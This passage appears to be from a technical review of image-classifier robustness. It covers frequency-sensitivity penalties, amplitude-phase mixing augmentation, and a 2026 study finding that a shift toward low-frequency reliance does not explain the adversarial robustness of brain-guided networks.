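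The penalties changed which frequencies the networks used. With everything above 5 cycles removed from the CIFAR-10 test images, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 18.6% of them correctly, while the low-frequency version classified 78.3%. Training on filtered images is a much less flexible way to control which frequencies a network uses. Networks trained only on the middle frequencies of CIFAR-10 images reached 33.8% accuracy on unfiltered images, compared with 90.6% for networks trained with the middle-frequency penalty.

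The next table gives accuracy in percent on unperturbed images and on images with single waves of length 4, averaged over all frequencies.

| Where the penalty keeps sensitivity | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, waves | SVHN, unperturbed | SVHN, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.9 | 31.5 | 96.4 | 77.4 |
| Low frequencies | 87.1 | 47.5 | 95.1 | 91.0 |
| Middle frequencies | 90.6 | 54.3 | 93.1 | 70.9 |
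| All frequencies | 87.9 | 48.7 | 96.4 | 71.1 |

On CIFAR-10, all three penalties made the network less vulnerable to waves but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by 4 to 8 points. On SVHN, only the low-frequency penalty helped, and the other two made the network more vulnerable to waves than ordinary training did.

The heat maps show that fragility shifted to different frequencies. The low-frequency networks made most of their errors at low frequencies, and the middle-frequency networks made most of theirs at middle frequencies. PGD perturbations shifted too, and those against the middle-frequency network had most of their power in the middle band. The wave training by Soklaski and colleagues instead lowered errors throughout the heat map, probably because it included waves of every frequency.

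With the low-frequency penalty, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 87.1% to 84.6% without shifting the network's sensitivity any further.

The results on corrupted images are harder to attribute to frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption on 25 ImageNet classes, but not random noise. The low-frequency penalty, with λ at 1, raised accuracy on defocused images from 59.2% to 71.5%, as expected, because blur mostly removes high frequencies. The version that encourages sensitivity to all frequencies, with λ at 0.5, improved accuracy on all 12 corruptions and on unperturbed images.

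But the high-frequency penalty, also at 0.5, improved accuracy on 11 of the 12. Opposite changes in frequency sensitivity both seemed to help, perhaps because each also made the network 2.7 to 3.9 points more accurate on unperturbed images. The gains depended heavily on λ. Doubling λ for the all-frequency version lowered accuracy on foggy images from 59.7% to 40.5%, below an ordinary network's 44.6%.

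Krishnamachari and colleagues studied the spectra of adversarial perturbations but did not report how accurate the regularized networks were under attack. Their results show that training can change which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, but not that this makes the network harder to attack.

### Mixing amplitude and phase between images

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) changes all frequencies at once. It combines the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another, transforms the result back to pixels, and keeps the label of the image that supplied the phases. In one example, an image with the phases of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle still looked like a revolver to people, but a convolutional network labeled it a jigsaw puzzle. Training on such mixtures should make a network rely less on amplitude.

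The four-pixel row (1, 4, 1, 0) peaks at the second pixel. Combining its phases with the amplitudes of (2, 2, 0, 0) gives (1, 2.41, 1, −0.41). The values change, but the peak stays at the second pixel because the phases determine where the waves line up.

Chen and colleagues also mixed differently altered copies of the same image. Together, both kinds of mixing lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% to 10.0% across four architectures, compared with 12.5% for AugMix. For a WideResNet, the error was 9.1%, slightly lower than the 9.9% that Soklaski and colleagues got from AugMix with waves.

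On ImageNet, it is unclear whether adding waves or mixing works better. Studies usually report the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and averages the results. For a ResNet-50, Vaish and colleagues measured 68.0% with waves, 72.7% with mixing, and 66.7% with both. But Chen and colleagues had reported 65.0% for mixing in their own training runs, which would put mixing ahead.

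Unlike most of these studies, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy under a strong attack. With a pixel limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with FGSM had 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding both kinds of mixing raised this to 45.7%. Accuracy on unperturbed images also rose, from 83.3% to 84.3%. The gain under attack is small compared with the effect on corruptions. Because both networks were adversarially trained, the comparison doesn't show whether mixing alone provides any protection.

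*HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) combines this method with a swap of frequency bands. It blurs one image, adds the fine detail that blurring would remove from another, and keeps the label of the blurred image. In the extended version, the blurred image also receives the amplitudes of a third image. Using the label of the image that supplied the fine detail instead severely reduced performance.

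With the standard deviation of the blur fixed at 0.5 pixels, a three-pixel filter gave the best balance between accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. It keeps 57% of the fastest horizontal wave and 33% of a one-pixel checkerboard. Even the finest detail in the mixture therefore comes partly from the image that supplies the label, so training is less likely to make the network ignore high frequencies altogether. Yucel and colleagues also report better adversarial robustness, but for that test they combined their method with FGSM adversarial training.

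### Low-frequency reliance and adversarial robustness

The most direct test of whether frequency reliance explains adversarial robustness is *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts with networks whose last hidden layer was trained to match recordings of human brain activity, a method called neural guidance. Guidance from higher regions of the visual system had made networks more robust than guidance from early regions. Guidance from random signals or from brain responses to the wrong images didn't produce the same benefit.

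One proposed explanation was that guidance makes networks rely more on low frequencies. Another involved the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which earlier research had found especially important for human object recognition. Shao and colleagues compared ten guided and control networks with an ordinary one, measuring frequency reliance from the spectra of successful PGD attacks. The table shows how changes in each band's share of attack power correlated with gains in robustness.

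| Cycles across the image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These correlations seem to support both explanations. To test for causation, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on selected frequency bands. They kept the amplitude of every Fourier coefficient in a training image but randomized the phases outside the chosen band, so the other frequencies were still present but no longer helped the network recognize the object. They altered 30% of the training images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one.

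All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes, with five random starts for each condition. Shao and colleagues attacked them with PGD at seven per-pixel limits, from 1/255 to 7/255, and summarized the results as the area under the accuracy curve.

Training networks to rely on low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. Training them to rely on the 28-to-56 band made them less robust, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Encouraging reliance on both bands also reduced robustness, although it produced a spectrum more like that of the guided networks. The attack spectra shifted toward the chosen bands, so the poor results weren't simply due to the training failing to change the networks.

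The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks under similar conditions. The shifts in these networks' attack spectra were about two to four times as large as in the guided networks, but their robustness gains were modest. One type didn't outperform any of the seven guided networks, and the other only matched the network guided by the lateral occipital region, whose low-frequency reliance had barely changed. **A much larger shift toward low frequencies did not reproduce the robustness that guidance provided.**

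Ordinary filtering gave no robustness advantage, and it shifted the networks' frequency reliance less precisely than phase scrambling did. Low frequencies still seem to matter somewhat, since scrambling only the phases below 3.5 cycles made networks less robust and did more harm than scrambling only the 28-to-56 band.

The evidence against the 28-to-56 band has a possible flaw. The published settings center the mask that protects this band at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles, which is below the band. The attack spectra did shift toward the intended band, so this may be a misprint or a difference in units. The study also relied on PGD, without AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking.

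Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Consistent with this, the networks with a frequency bias were hardly more similar to the brain recordings than ordinary networks. Shao and colleagues also note that earlier work improved robustness with a fixed low-pass layer at the input, but that result is hard to interpret because such a layer changes the gradients that the attack follows.

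The measure of frequency reliance suggests a simpler reason for the mismatch. An attack spectrum shows how a perturbation's power is divided among frequencies, but not how large a perturbation the network withstands. In the linear theory, that size depends on the margin divided by a norm of the weights. A guided network could therefore become more robust by lowering its sensitivity at every frequency while the proportions stay almost the same, and a low-frequency network could change the proportions greatly but remain just as sensitive overall. Comparing the size of the input gradient with the score margin in both kinds of network would test this explanation.
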